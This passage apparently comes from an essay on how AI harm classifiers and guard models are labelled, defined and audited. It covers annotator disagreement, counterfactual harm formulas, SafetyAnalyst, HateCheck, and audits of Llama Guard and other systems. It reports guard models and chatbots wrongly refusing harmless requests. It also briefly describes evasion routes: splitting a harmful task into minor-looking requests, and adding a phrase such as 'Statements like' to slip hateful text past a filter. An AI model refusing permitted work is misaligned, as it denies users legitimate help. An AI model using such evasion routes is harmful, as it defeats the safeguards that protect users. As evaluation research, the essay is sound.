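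Disputed cases may matter most. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, annotators' agreement about the models' answers had an average kappa of only 0.31. Agreement was lowest for pity, at 0.09, and higher for physical harm. A fifth person settled the disputed cases, judging 57 harmful and 86 safe. That is a harm rate of 40%, compared with 17.5% for the cases on which annotators had agreed. Leaving out the disputed cases would have made the models look safer, although the 40% figure depends heavily on one person's judgement.

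Replacing human annotators with language models does not settle which labels are right. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models as annotators on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that every pair gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items.

### A measurement, a report or a ruling

Whether an annotator who disagrees has made a mistake depends on what a label is. A label could be a measurement of a fact about harm, a report of how someone reacts, or a ruling on behalf of whoever sets the standard. The complaint that a system "only reproduces labels" is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

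Suppose first that whether a post is harmful does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. A label meant to record whether the post is harmful can then be wrong even if every annotator chose it. On this view, the majority was probably wrong about the woman's post, because she threatened nobody and asking for advice may make her safer. The complaint that AI only reproduces human labels is then serious, because a system that copies the labels also copies their errors, and tests based on those labels count the errors as correct. The complaint is much weaker if the labels are accurate.

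Finding the errors is difficult because annotators cannot observe harm directly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the outcome people care about, *Y*\*, from the label in the data, *Y*. For example, a model meant to identify patients in medical need may instead predict the cost of their care, and one meant to predict whether people will commit another crime may instead predict whether the police will arrest them again. Nobody observes toxicity directly either, and an annotation is at best an indirect measurement of it. If annotators consistently react to the words "kill you" instead of to danger, collecting more labels of the same kind will not bring *Y* closer to *Y*\*.

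Guerdan and colleagues point out that people see only what follows from the action they took. If the platform removes the woman's post, it never learns whether her neighbours would have helped her, or whether her ex would have seen the post and become more dangerous. If the post stays up, the platform may find out what happens next, but not what would have happened if it had removed the post. People may also rely on information that the model lacks. A moderator who knew that her ex had attacked her before might judge the post differently, and the model would have to predict that verdict from text that doesn't contain the reason for it.

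The measurement account therefore defines error clearly but gives developers few ways to detect it. It also needs a definition of harm, because the woman's fear, her safety and her readers' distress are different things to measure.

A label might instead report the annotator's reaction, as in an opinion survey. It would then be mistaken if she clicked the wrong button, misread the post or gave an answer she did not believe. Munir and colleagues cite research on workers who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. If the platform had asked the five annotators how the woman's post struck them, "harmful" could be an accurate report from someone alarmed by the quoted threat, even though the woman was the one in danger. It would be inaccurate if that annotator had stopped reading too early and would have reacted differently to the whole post. The combined label "harmful"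 is also a poor report because it leaves out the two dissenting votes, whereas a label of 0.6 would at least show the three-to-two split.

On this account, the system should reproduce human labels, just as an opinion poll should reproduce people's opinions, so it is no criticism to say that it only does that. But the labels alone don't give a platform sufficient reason to remove something. If 60% of people would call the woman's post harmful, the platform knows how people judge the post, but it still needs a reason why their reaction should decide what happens to it.

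Content policies fit a third account better, on which a label is a ruling. The platform decides what its rules forbid, and annotators apply them on its behalf. A label is mistaken if the annotator misapplied the rule. The woman's request for advice does not clearly fit the guideline's exception, so "harmful" may be the correct ruling even though her post is harmless. The annotator who saw that she was in danger would have a good reason to change the rule, but perhaps not to give a different label under it. If the platform's policy team never meant the rule to cover threats against the person posting, the three "harmful" labels are mistakes. If the team never considered the question, there may be no correct label until it decides.

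A system that reproduces correct rulings is working properly, and anyone who dislikes the results should object to the rule or to the platform's right to make it. The complaint that a system only reproduces human labels is fair if those labels misapply the rule, or if the platform infers rulings from factual answers. The experiment on facts and rules suggests that an annotator who says a post contains a threat is not necessarily saying that it should be removed. Outsiders can rarely check for such mistakes. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so with each label. In the woman's case, these records would have shown which annotators had considered the exception.

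Many datasets do not fit any of these accounts well. Röttger and colleagues complain that most developers neither openly ask annotators for their opinions nor hold them to a single standard. A model trained on such labels may reproduce annotators' opinions on some posts and their application of a standard on others, and its developer cannot tell which.

### Does choosing a jury justify the verdict?

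When people's views conflict, a system that gives one verdict has to favour some views over others. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose a method that makes developers choose openly whose views count. They demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The 17,280 annotators had also reported details such as their gender, race, age and political affiliation. Annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time on whether a comment was toxic at all.

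The method first predicts how every annotator would rate a new comment from 0 to 4. Gordon and colleagues adapted a type of model that companies use to recommend films. The model combines the comment's text, the groups an annotator belongs to and that annotator's own ratings, so it can learn that a particular woman rates comments differently from most women.

The developer then chooses the jury's composition. She might fill twelve seats with six women and six men, or reserve four seats for Black women when a comment concerns a Black woman. The system randomly selects annotators who fit these descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of their averages, so a few unusual jurors or bad predictions have little effect. It also shows how often a jury of the same composition would have reached a different verdict, and the smallest change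 in composition that would reverse the verdict.

Suppose the system predicts that 60% of annotators who have never received a threat would call the woman's post harmful, but only 20% of those who have. If all twelve jurors come from the first group, the average vote for "harmful" is 60%. If half the seats go to people who have received threats, it falls to 40%. Four such seats are enough to bring it below half, to about 47%. The developer can therefore reverse the verdict by changing the makeup of the jury, even if the post and everyone's opinion of it stay the same.

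The makeup of the jury also mattered in a test with 18 moderators of online communities. Compared with the juries implied by the dataset, theirs had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, which changed 14% of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. An error of 0.62 is still large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic".

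Gordon and colleagues give two reasons for favouring some jurors. One is that gay and transgender people may understand transphobic comments better than the general population does. If a label is a measurement, this is a good reason provided that the chosen jurors are more accurate, which counting their votes would not establish. The other reason is that women and Black people are common targets of online harassment and so have more at stake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which examines the role of human feedback in training language models, interprets jury learning as relying on the jurors' authority rather than on their labels as evidence. On that reading, justifying the verdict requires defending the jurors' right to decide, which the method does not do. Gordon and colleagues accept this and hold the developer responsible for choosing the jurors.

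The choice of jury therefore needs its own justification, but this is still progress, because majority voting also relies on a jury, made up of whoever happened to do the labelling, and usually nobody has to defend its membership. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which simulated moderation teams of different compositions, concludes that gaps in who does the moderating leave some people less protected than others from comments they find toxic.

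But the way a developer picks the jury can make the justification circular. In an example from *Jury Learning*, the owner of a news-sharing site tries different juries and prefers one whose decisions make more sense to her and her members. If she chose it because its verdicts already seemed right, she cannot cite the jury as evidence that they are right. She later invites members to test juries and agree on one. This gives them a say in the standard that applies to them, which is a better basis for a ruling, but their agreement does not make the verdicts accurate measurements of harm.

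The simulated jurors also never talk to one another. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which structured discussion brought out context that a vote had missed. If one juror would notice that the woman was the target of the threat, jury learning would count that juror's predicted vote without passing on the reason to the other jurors.

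## Can harm be worked out from a definition instead of learned from examples?

If labels are unreliable, a developer might start from a definition of harm instead. A system could then work out from the facts of the woman's situation whether her post harms anyone, and it would not matter that three annotators had marked it harmful. Philosophers have long argued about how to define harm, and since 2022 computer scientists have turned some of their proposals into formulas.

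### Worse off than otherwise

The best-known definition is the counterfactual comparative account. In the standard wording, which Carlson (2018) sets out, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. The ex's message harmed the woman, since without it she would not be afraid. Her post contains the same words, but she would probably be no better off if she had not posted them. Because the definition depends on how people fare and not on the words, it separates two texts that a classifier may confuse.

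Some rival accounts define harm without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Rabenberg's *Harm* mentions a historical view, which compares a person's condition across time. This view wrongly implies that a doctor who slows an incurable disease harms her patient, because he is worse off than he was a year ago. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin uses no comparison at all and defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. The woman's fear would count as a harm under this definition, but we would still have to show which event caused it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that the formal methods for finding causes also rely on what would have happened otherwise.

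The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one cause does damage that a second cause was about to do. In a case from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe. An AI company could use the same argument to excuse a chatbot that told a man how to hurt someone, if he would have found the instructions elsewhere a minute later.

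Some philosophers reply that the heart attack and the cannonball harmed Batman together, because he would have lived if neither had happened. But this makes the cannonball part of the harm, even though Batman was already dead when it hit him. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* blames the difficulty on judging every act by the same comparison, and proposes that only some alternatives matter when deciding whether an act harmed anyone. Another reply uses theories of causation in which an event can cause a death that would have happened anyway.

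The definition also seems to count too many things as harm. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the definition implies that Batman harmed him, but most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls such cases one of the most serious challenges to the account. They matter for AI because a chatbot that refuses to advise the woman may leave her worse off than if it had answered, and its developer has to decide whether that is a harm.

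One reply is that Robin had no claim to the clubs, so the act should be compared with a world in which he doesn't get them. Carlson doubts that specifying the alternative this way helps much. Bradley concluded from such problems that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent concepts.

### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account but make the comparison explicit. For a finite number of possible outcomes, their formula for the harm an action caused is

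*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) = Σ *P*(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* is the circumstances that the action could not change, such as a patient's medical history, and *y* is what happened. *ā* is the default action, used for comparison. *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome the default would have produced, and the sum runs over its possible values *y*′. *M* is a causal model, which specifies how actions, circumstances and chance produce outcomes. *P* is the probability of each alternative outcome according to *M*, given what did happen. *U* is utility, a number for how well off the person is. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so cases where the default would have been worse cannot cancel out the harm.

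Suppose half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment A saves 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures the disease but kills 20% of patients at random. Out of 100 patients, A saves 30 of the 50 who would have died, so 80 survive. B kills 20, so 80 survive as well.

If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment A has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. A patient who dies after treatment B had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm to her is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, so B's expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This means that for every 100 patients treated, B kills 10 who would otherwise have lived.

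Survival rates alone cannot show this difference. If 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it, its expected harm could be anything from 0, if everyone who dies with the treatment would also have died without it, to 0.2, if all of them would have lived. A developer needs the causal model to narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues then subtract *λ* times the harm from the utility, where *λ* measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. With any *λ* above zero, A scores higher than B. If B killed only 16% of patients, its survival rate would rise to 84% and its expected harm would fall to 0.08. B would then score higher only if 0.84 − 0.08*λ* were greater than 0.80, which requires a *λ* below 0.5. The choice of *λ* can matter a great deal in practice. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the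 treatment effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any reward that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will lead to needless harm after some change in conditions, even if the system is retrained with that reward. Suppose people's feedback has taught a system to penalise deaths after treatment B more than deaths after treatment A, so it correctly chooses A. If conditions change so that A kills patients at random and B merely fails to save some, the same reward will still favour A. The theorem does not show that such changes are common, and people could revise their feedback, but to revise it correctly they would have to know who would have lived without treatment.

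Preemption, where one act prevents another, requires a further choice. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob. In a second case, Alice shoots a prisoner dead to spare him from being tortured to death, and many would say that she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues observe that the two cases have the same causal model. To get the expected verdicts, they ignore the theft's effect on Eve but include the shooting's effect on the torturer. The formula can give either answer in each case, so someone has to decide which effects count.

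Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if her utility is below the default and if the event happening instead of some alternative caused her to get this outcome instead of a better one. They test for causation by removing the event while holding some other actual facts fixed. In the Batman case, they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. If the heart attack is then removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

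Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default utility. If Robin could expect nothing, he is not below the default, so Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's loyal caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default includes clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a waiter who gets no tip. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in the United States and in Europe, but only the American waiter could expect a tip, so only he is harmed.

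Their example of a self-driving car shows how a formal definition can help even when it does not settle a dispute. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car swerves into a fence and injures him. The manufacturer's model includes only two options, the fence or a worse collision. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative would have left him worse off. Bob adds a third option, an immediate warning, and claims that it would have let him avoid both the fence and the vehicle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The two sides can now argue about whether the model should include a warning and what Bob would have done if he had received one.

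The two teams also criticise each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens's formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. They also challenge Beckers's use of a default utility with a case in which Alice steals money from Bob and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If Bob's default utility is what he had at the start, the theft did not harm him, because he ends up with just as much. In both cases, a suitable default gives the right verdict, but then the verdict guides the choice of default as much as the other way round.

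### Systems that list harms and benefits

To apply either formula to a post or a request, someone must first work out what that post or request might cause. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for this step when judging whether a chatbot would do harm by answering a request. The model lists the people and groups that a helpful answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It then rates how likely, serious and immediate each effect would be. A "low" likelihood means under 30%, and "high" means over 70%. To train a small model to write these lists, Li and colleagues had larger models produce 18.5 million such details for about 19,000 requests.

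A separate formula combines the effects into a single score:

harmfulness = Σ *w*(action) × *w*(likelihood) × *w*(extent) × *w*(immediacy)

Each *w* is a weight, benefits count as negative, and the sum runs over every listed effect. A request that scores above zero is classed as unsafe. "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scored −0.05, so it was narrowly classed as safe. The main harms were to people scammers might target, and the main benefits were to people and businesses that would learn to recognise a scam. A company that serves vulnerable customers could increase the weight on deception so that the system refuses the request.

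The system has 28 weights that anyone can read. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, ahead of harm to children, and Li and colleagues treat a benefit as only 7.59% as important as a harm. A parent or a doctor might well object to these values. When the researchers shuffled the ratings of how serious the effects were, the F1 score on ordinary requests in one test only fell from 90.9 to 90.7, so the system's verdicts there depended very little on whether a harm was significant or catastrophic. This would be much harder to discover about a classifier that gives only a score.

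But Li and colleagues derived the weights from labels, choosing those that best predicted whether 500 requests had been labelled harmful or benign. They describe the weights as measuring the values of the people or language models that supplied the labels. They also suspect that the labels took too little account of the benefits of a helpful answer. This possible bias was visible because people could read the weights, but fitting the weights to the labels had built it into the system.

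The listed consequences can also be wrong or incomplete. When 20 people checked harms that the small model had listed, they rated the stated effect plausible only 54% of the time. When asked about a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, the system failed to identify the physical danger to the babies, and changing the weights cannot make up for a harm that isn't listed.

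On public tests, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2, compared with 71.7 for the best of the specialised moderation systems and 81.6 for OpenAI's general model GPT-4. These scores again measure agreement with labels, and the competing systems are now old. SafetyAnalyst also took about 6 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 seconds for the runner-up among the specialised systems. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) instead presents a guard model trained only on verdicts. It argues that written reasoning adds computation and can make a model miss more harm when false alarms must be rare. If the only goal is agreement with labels, listing consequences may not be worth the extra computation.

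### Later versions and the judgements they need

Later work has also used such lists to study how people judge harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests, most of them borderline. They used SafetyAnalyst to describe the possible harms and another model to identify the values at stake. These descriptions explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests linked to child harm, self-harm and crime, and lower ratings to those linked to psychological and social harm. A developer who based her weights on these ratings might give little importance to the woman's fear, and the ratings cannot show whether that would be right.

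*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts instead. Its framework rates a request on how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage the attack could do, how much skill the answer contains, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things. For example, scanning private code for weaknesses contributes little to an attack, much less than writing a program that exploits them. The experts ignore the user's stated purpose because an attacker can lie about it. In one test, three leading models refused a request but complied with another that had a different introduction and asked for the same actions.

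Linder and colleagues call their framework a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement, and leave the final policy to each organisation. If an answer could contribute to several attacks, the organisation must decide whether to average the risks or use the worst case. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look minor, so rating them one at a time may miss the danger. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) leaves more of the judgement to the model. An LLM judge scores likelihood, severity and safeguards from 1 to 7, explains why each score is not one point higher or lower, and then describes how the risks combine.

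A platform could make a similar calculation for the woman's post. In this example, the numbers are invented. Compared with removing the post, leaving it up gives a 40% chance that a neighbour helps her, scored at 10 points, and a 5% chance that her ex sees it and attacks her, scored at −60 points. Readers' distress subtracts 0.5. The total is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the post should stay. The woman could challenge any of these figures. If her ex has left the country, the risk of an attack may be far below 5%. If he lives next door and the risk is 7%, the total falls to −0.7 and removal becomes the better choice.

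The default matters just as much. Suppose the platform could show the post only to neighbours she trusts, with the same help and distress but no risk of an attack. Compared with that option, leaving the post public makes her 3 points worse off. The values and the weight on harm are also open to dispute. Someone had to decide that an attack is six times as bad as a neighbour's help is good, and that readers' distress belongs on the same scale. If the platform counts harms 15% more heavily than benefits, the original total drops just below zero and the platform removes the post.

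None of these choices follows from the definition of harm, and even an agreed total would not settle whether the post breaks the platform's written rule. With the calculation, the platform can still reach a verdict that most of its annotators rejected and say which assumptions led to it. But if the platform tunes the weights until the results match its old labels, the woman's total will fall back below zero, because three of the five annotators voted "harmful".

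## Does the system respond to what makes something harmful?

If a platform estimates the effects of the woman's post one by one, anyone can see which estimate decided the verdict. A harm classifier gives only a score, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which features of a text affect it. They have often found that the score depends on proxies rather than on what makes a text harmful.

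### How a classifier learns to use a proxy

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced Jigsaw's early false alarms over sentences such as "I am a gay man" to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Suppose 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set. Out of 100,000 comments, 9,600 would be toxic. The word "gay" would appear in 500 comments, and 288 of those, or about 58%, would be toxic. A model that ignored the word and gave every comment a score of 0.096 would have an average loss of about 1.39 on these 500 comments. If it gave them a score of 0.58 instead, the loss would fall to about 0.68. Using the word brings the model's scores closer to the labels, even though the word doesn't make any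 of the comments toxic.

A model could lower the loss further by learning how people use the word, but on the same assumption, the training data held only about 270 harmless comments that contained it. Dixon and colleagues explain that with too little data, no error signal forces a model to make such distinctions. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that works in its training data but not in general.

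To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences about different groups, half of them toxic. The average ROC AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The gain was small, but the comparison suggests that it came from the choice of passages rather than the amount of added data. On ordinary test comments, the ROC AUC was about 0.96 with or without the correction. Those comments came from the same source as the training data, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut.

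A proxy can also enter through the labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) mentions annotators' biases as one possible source of bias, along with the make-up of a site's users and how developers choose comments to label. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. When the researchers told annotators that a tweet was in this dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore probably depended on what annotators didn't know about the dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all of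 them.

The two problems need different remedies. If the labels are right but the sample is unbalanced, adding harmless examples can help. If annotators misread a dialect, a model trained on more of their labels will learn the same mistake, and testing it against those labels won't reveal the mistake.

### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can look for a proxy by writing two texts that differ in a single feature and comparing their scores. Some changes should affect the verdict and others should not. The table applies this test to the woman's post, using invented scores for a classifier that has learned a shortcut.

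| Version | Wording | What the score should do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | My ex sent me this last night: "I know where you live and I am going to kill you." I don't know if he means it. What should I do? | (starting point) | 0.84 |
| Threat reversed | I sent my ex this last night: "I know where you live and I am going to kill you." He doesn't know if I mean it. What should I do? | Rise | 0.85 |
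| Threat reworded | The original, but the message reads: "I know where you live and you won't wake up tomorrow." | Stay the same | 0.35 |
| Religion added | The original, but it begins: "My Muslim ex sent me this last night." | Stay the same | 0.91 |

In the second version the writer has made a death threat and not withdrawn it, yet the score hardly changes. The score falls by more than half when the post expresses the same danger in other words, and it rises when the post mentions a religion. This classifier responds to "kill you" and "Muslim" but not to who is threatening whom. If the score instead rose sharply when the threat was reversed and stayed about the same in the last two versions, that would be evidence against reliance on these words.

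One set of texts is not enough, however, because a classifier could pass by treating "sent me" as a sign that the writer is a victim. To rule this out, the auditor could add a post such as "My ex sent me a wedding invitation. I know where he lives and I am going to kill him." Other proxies are always possible, so the evidence becomes convincing only after the classifier passes tests with many different changes to the texts.

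*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests for hate-speech detectors, made comparisons of this kind on a larger scale. The researchers wrote sentences with a gap for the name of a group and filled it with seven different groups, giving 421 sentences for each. One model they tested, a version of Google's language model BERT trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets, classified only 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Perspective API was right about 80% of the time for every group, but other tests in *HateCheck* showed that it still relied heavily on certain words.

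The method also depends on the auditor's view of what should matter. If the platform's guideline forbids quoting any threat unless the writer condemns it, the original and the reversed version may both break the rule, in which case similar scores would not be a fault. It is also hard to change only one feature. For example, if the woman mentions that her ex is Muslim, she might seem to suggest that his religion explains the threat, which some readers would find objectionable. Comparing "Muslim" with "Catholic" would be a fairer test. If the system reads a written policy, the auditor can also change the policy instead of the post.

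### Testing one function at a time

Unlike a single accuracy figure, a test suite organised by function, meaning the specific ability each test checks, shows which kinds of text a system gets wrong. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 functions, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept the 29 for which they could write clear examples. Of these, 18 test whether a model recognises a type of hate, such as a direct threat. The other 11 use harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Five annotators checked every example, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

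One of the tests resembles the woman's case because its examples quote hateful statements to denounce them. Perspective classified only 15.6% of these correctly, and two versions of BERT classified 26.6% and 32.9% correctly. A commercial tool called SiftNinja scored 79.8%, but mostly because it labelled nearly everything harmless. It recognised only 4.5% of direct threats. A good result on harmless texts is therefore informative only if the system also recognises similar texts that are harmful.

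Perspective passed such a double test for swear words. It correctly classified all the hateful texts that contained them and 98% of the harmless ones, which is good evidence that it did not treat swearing as a sign of hate. For slurs, it correctly classified 66% of the hateful uses but only 28% of the reclaimed uses by members of the targeted group. So the same model can rely on a proxy for one kind of text and not for another.

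These results are more than five years old. XSTest, which some of the same researchers built from harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse, is more relevant to guard models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it to test Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, but only on requests that a chatbot had wrongly refused. The guard model correctly classified 84% of those refused by Llama 2, but only half of those refused by Llama 3 or by Alibaba's Qwen2. This selection makes the test unusually hard, and Llama Guard 3 is no longer new. Still, it wrongly flagged many of the requests, so it probably shares some shortcuts with the chatbots that refused them.

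Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks that weakness. Their examples average fewer than nine words and have no surrounding conversation, and the tests leave out disputed cases such as jokes. The suite also uses one definition of hate, under which "I will hurt you" is non-hateful because it does not target a protected group. A platform that wanted to detect threats would need different tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

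A developer can also weaken a test suite by training a model on similar examples. Röttger and colleagues suggest that more training examples of counter-speech would probably help the models they tested. But if most of the new examples begin "Statements like", a model may learn to treat that phrase as a sign that the text is harmless. It would then pass the tests by relying on a new proxy, and anyone could get hateful text past it by adding those two words.

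### An audit of filters and guard models

Ready-made test sentences can miss problems that appear in ordinary text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) instead took sentences that mention gender or regional origin from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used these sentences to audit four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before training a language model: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They also audited the guard models Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

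All three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. The rates were 38% and 22% for Llama Guard 3, and 68% and 44% for Qwen3Guard. The models also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The largest gap was for mentions of Central America. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of these, compared with 26% for other regions.

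These gaps are a reason to suspect a proxy, but the sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned. The researchers calculated the rates only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The list of sexual terms flagged 99% of the Central American sentences, so the guard models may have reacted to sexual content rather than to the region. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender", or one region with another, in the same sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

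Two of the guard models agreed moderately well with the list of sexual terms (kappa of about 0.50), while Llama Guard 3 agreed less (0.25). Stranisci and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that guard models depend on vocabulary. It is weak evidence by itself, because a system that understood the sentences perfectly would also flag many that contain sexual words if its policy restricted sexual content. Each guard model also marked as unsafe between about 3,900 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's verdicts on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not designed to detect.

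The researchers also had people judge 500 of the sentences. They grouped the sentences by which systems had flagged them and deliberately included more of those on which filters and guard models disagreed. Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, independently decided whether they would remove each text. They could also describe the harm that might follow from keeping it and from removing it. Their decisions matched 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, so when one wanted to remove a text, the other agreed only about half the time.

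The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The sample contained so many disputed sentences that these figures are not general false-alarm rates. The tasks also differed, since the students decided whether to remove a text from a collection, while the guard models treated each sentence as something a user had typed to a chatbot. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators cannot represent how judgements of harm vary between cultures.

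The students' reasons are more revealing than the percentages. Stranisci and colleagues sorted them into categories, and in each area they found reasons on both sides:

| Area | Harm in keeping the text | Sentences | Harm in removing the text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Reduces a group's representation | 37 |
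| Politics | Presents politics in a slanted way | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

The wording of a text often didn't settle which harm mattered more. One student wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it, but the table lists similar advertisements as reasons for removal. One of the toxicity classifiers flagged a sentence about examining warts, but a student thought that removing it would deprive people with warts of useful health information. The woman's post would belong with first-person testimony. A system that reacts only to the threat in the post may recognise one harm correctly and still miss what the neighbourhood would lose if the post were removed.

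### Extracting rules from verdicts

The audits so far test features that the auditors chose in advance. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, try to discover the features from a system's verdicts. They applied their method to Llama Guard and to Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, where they work.

The method first explains single verdicts. In one example, a guard model wrongly flags as harmful a question about how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. A separate language model proposes reasons for calling the question harmful or harmless. A tool called LIME alters the text many times and estimates which words push the verdict each way. "Cut off" pushes it towards harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" push it towards harmless. Another language model then discards any proposed reason that these words don't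 support. The resulting explanation is that the guard model flagged the question because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

A second procedure, called GloVE, combines many such explanations into general rules. It groups similar reasons, has a language model suggest labels for each group, and keeps the label that covers the most reasons. After several rounds, it produces rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y". The researchers then apply these rules to texts and measure how often the verdicts match the guard model's. They call this rate fidelity.

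Suppose the method produced the rule "harmful if the writer threatens someone" for the invented platform's classifier. High fidelity would be evidence against a keyword shortcut if the test included many posts that contain "kill you" but no threat from the writer. On ordinary posts, a rule about threats and a rule about the words "kill you" would give nearly the same verdicts, so fidelity could not show which rule the classifier follows. An extracted rule that mentioned only violent words would be a clear warning sign of such a shortcut.

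The extracted rules had fidelity above 90% for both guard models on HarmBench. But a rule that called everything harmful could also score this high, because HarmBench consists of harmful requests and a guard model may flag nearly all of them. On XSTest, which contains many harmless requests with alarming words, fidelity was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for Llama Guard. The rules were therefore less informative on some of the texts where an auditor would most want to know what a system responds to.

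Even if the rules predicted every one of the guard model's verdicts, they could still fail to describe what produced them. The word analysis provides some evidence of this because it tests the guard model directly. But it identified only the phrase "cut off", which another language model interpreted as a concern about severed heads. The guard model may have reacted to the phrase alone. A model's explanations of its own verdicts can also be persuasive without being accurate.

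The rules were also hard to use. Gajcin et al. asked 18 colleagues to predict a guard model's verdicts on ten prompts. Those who had seen GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen rules from an older method based on single words. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither group did much better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a rule set can closely match a system's verdicts and still be hard for people to understand.

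### Finding and altering internal representations

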